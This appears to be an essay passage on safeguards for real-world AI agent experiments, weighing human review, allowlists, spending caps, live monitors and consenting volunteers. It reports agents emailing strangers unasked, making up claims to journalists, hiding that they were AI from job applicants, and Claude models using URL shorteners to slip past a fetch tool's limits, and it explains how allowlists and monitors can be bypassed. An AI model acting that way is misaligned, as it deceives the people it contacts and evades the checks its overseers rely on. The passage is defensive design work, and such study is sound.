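The conditions for waiving consent are a useful test even where they aren't legally binding. The kindness emails probably posed minimal risk, but AI Village could have studied the agents' choices without delivering the emails, so a waiver was unnecessary. A team that needed to deliver them to see how people would react would be collecting information about the recipients, which would make them human subjects.

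Telling people they are dealing with an AI is not the same as asking for their consent. The email to Pike ended with a notice that it came from an AI system and that AI Village publishes all conversations with the system by default. Pike could read the notice only after he had received the email, and any reply would have become public.

### Blocking an attempt or removing the option

A safeguard can remove an option beforehand or stop an action after the agent attempts it. If a team lets an agent write an email and click Send, then holds the message in a queue, it sees the whole attempt, including whom the agent wrote to, which it would never learn if it had taken away the agent's email account.

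Andon Labs' reviewer blocked the vending machine agent's email to MIT, so nobody there had to answer it. The company still had evidence that the agent had tried to send it, but did not find out what the agent would have done if MIT had replied with a price.

| Safeguard | How it works | What the team may fail to see |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Discourages the attempt | What the agent would do without the rule |
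| Human review | Blocks after the attempt | Replies, and fast exchanges |
| Allowlist (a list of permitted sites or addresses) | Blocks after the attempt, if the software logs refusals | What would have happened on other sites |
| Spending cap | Blocks after the attempt | Large purchases and their consequences |
| Live monitor | Blocks after the attempt | The rest of the run, if the monitor ends it |
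| Consenting recipients | Lets the action through | Reactions of people who weren't expecting an agent |
| Guaranteed jobs for staff | Lets the action through | How staff behave when they could lose their income |
| Advance notice to firms | Lets the action through | How firms treat an unannounced agent |

AI Village's rule against unsolicited email comes first in the table because it is the easiest to implement. But it also limits what the staff can learn. Once the agents stop emailing strangers, the staff can see that the agents obey the rule, but not whom they would have contacted without it. The rule may also partly explain why the agents promoted their 2026 charity campaign mostly to other AI agents.

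### Reviewing outgoing messages

A reviewer would probably have noticed the made-up claims about the word game within each agent's first ten or so emails. The team could then have stopped the campaign, or kept holding the emails to see how far the claims went, without misleading any journalists.

Reviewing outgoing messages protects strangers and also helps the team find surprising behavior. The team has to read some of the log for that anyway, and outgoing messages are a good place to start because they show what the agent is willing to tell people.

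An agent that isn't told its messages are on hold may have no explanation for the lack of replies. This matters less for unsolicited email than for a conversation, since Heifer was the only charity that answered the agents. But a mailbox that shows a held message as sent gives the agent false information, which can produce false surprises later. The team can avoid this by telling the agent that some of its messages may be delayed or never delivered. This notice may make the agent write more carefully, so the team should use the same wording in every run it wants to compare.

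Review delays can distort a business more than a charity campaign. Mona already missed ordering deadlines on its own. If a reviewer held its orders overnight, it would miss more, and someone reading the log could blame the agent. The log should therefore record when the agent sent each message and when the reviewer released it.

Reviewing only messages to new contacts would reduce the delays and the work. It would have stopped all three emails to programmers, but not the "EMERGENCY" emails, because those went to suppliers Mona already dealt with. For existing contacts, the software could hold a second message about the same order until a person reviews it.

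### Allowlists and caps

An allowlist has to cover the agent's whole connection to the internet. Willison at first thought AI Village should have disabled the agents' Google accounts, but then realized that an agent with an unrestricted browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. The agent could get around an allowlist that applies only to the email program in the same way.

A permitted site can also lead to a forbidden one. This takes little ingenuity, as Claude models showed when they used URL shorteners to get around their fetch tool's limits. The software should check the final destination of each request as well as the first address, and log every refusal. Those logs are worth reading because an agent that tries five ways around a barrier reveals more than one that gives up after the first. The allowlist will produce fewer findings over time if the agent soon learns which sites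 work and stops trying others.

A spending cap protects the team's money more than it protects bystanders. The cap on each business in Make Me a Million-Bench probably prevented little surprising behavior, because no business came close to reaching it. The experiment's ban on unsolicited messages may have prevented more, since it left the agents with few customers to treat well or badly.

An agent can bother thousands of people by email at almost no cost. A cap on new contacts would limit this directly. With a cap of two per day, Opus 4.5 would have written to Hejlsberg and van Rossum but not to Pike, and the team would still have seen it try to email him. But a cap only limits the number of bystanders affected, and two people would still have received emails they had not agreed to.

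### Live monitors

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects such an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The attempt remains in the log, so the team keeps the main finding.

Ending the task is sensible when a model may be breaking out of a sandbox, but in long open-world experiments, false alarms could end many runs early. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm once every 20 hours on average, and each alarm ends the run. Only about 13 percent of runs would last 40 hours, so the team would rarely see behavior that takes that long to become possible. For an ordinary email or purchase, the monitor could block only that action and let the agent continue while a person checks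 it.

Designers also have to specify, at least roughly, what a monitor should look for. A monitor built to detect escapes might miss a polite false tip on a page that the model was allowed to visit. Monitors are therefore better used to back up a rule that holds everything sent to outsiders than to replace it.

### People who have agreed

If a team needs replies, it can recruit volunteers to receive messages from agents. They could agree months in advance, without knowing which day a message will arrive or what it will contain. When an agent writes to a charity, the software could redirect the email to a volunteer who has worked for one and can answer as the charity might. A volunteer could have sent the agents a polite refusal, as Heifer did.

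Volunteers will probably be more patient than strangers. AI Village's viewers were often its agents' audience and customers, so the agents' sales and subscriber counts are poor evidence of how they would do with the public. Volunteers are more useful for studying what an agent does after a reply than whether strangers would reply. The team should tell the agent that some of its correspondents are volunteers, to avoid having to lie to it.

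Employees who have agreed to work for an agent still need their income, and Andon Labs' pay guarantee covers part of the risk of losing it. Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee who was late was a finding before anyone acted on it. Carrying out the dismissal showed only one more thing, that Luna chose a replacement hastily. Andon Labs could have seen that too by moving the employee to another job in the company, which would have left Luna with the same vacancy to fill. Guaranteeing jobs may change how staff treat the agent, because it is easier to ignore a boss who can't take away their pay.

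Job applicants have no such guarantee, and Luna did not tell some of them that it was an AI. The software could add a line saying that Luna is an AI to every first message. If it adds the line only after Luna has finished writing, Andon Labs can still see whether Luna would have disclosed this on its own.

Advance notice works best with organizations that an agent will deal with repeatedly, such as the café's suppliers. Security firms that test a company's defenses usually get permission from its managers without warning the rest of the staff, and experimenters could do the same. The managers would get a phone number to call to stop the agent, while the person answering the emails would respond much as usual. Some firms will refuse, and those that agree may be unusually tolerant of mistakes.

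A team cannot warn the owners of randomly selected webpages in advance. If it wants the variety of random pages, it should save copies of them and let the agent submit forms on the copies.
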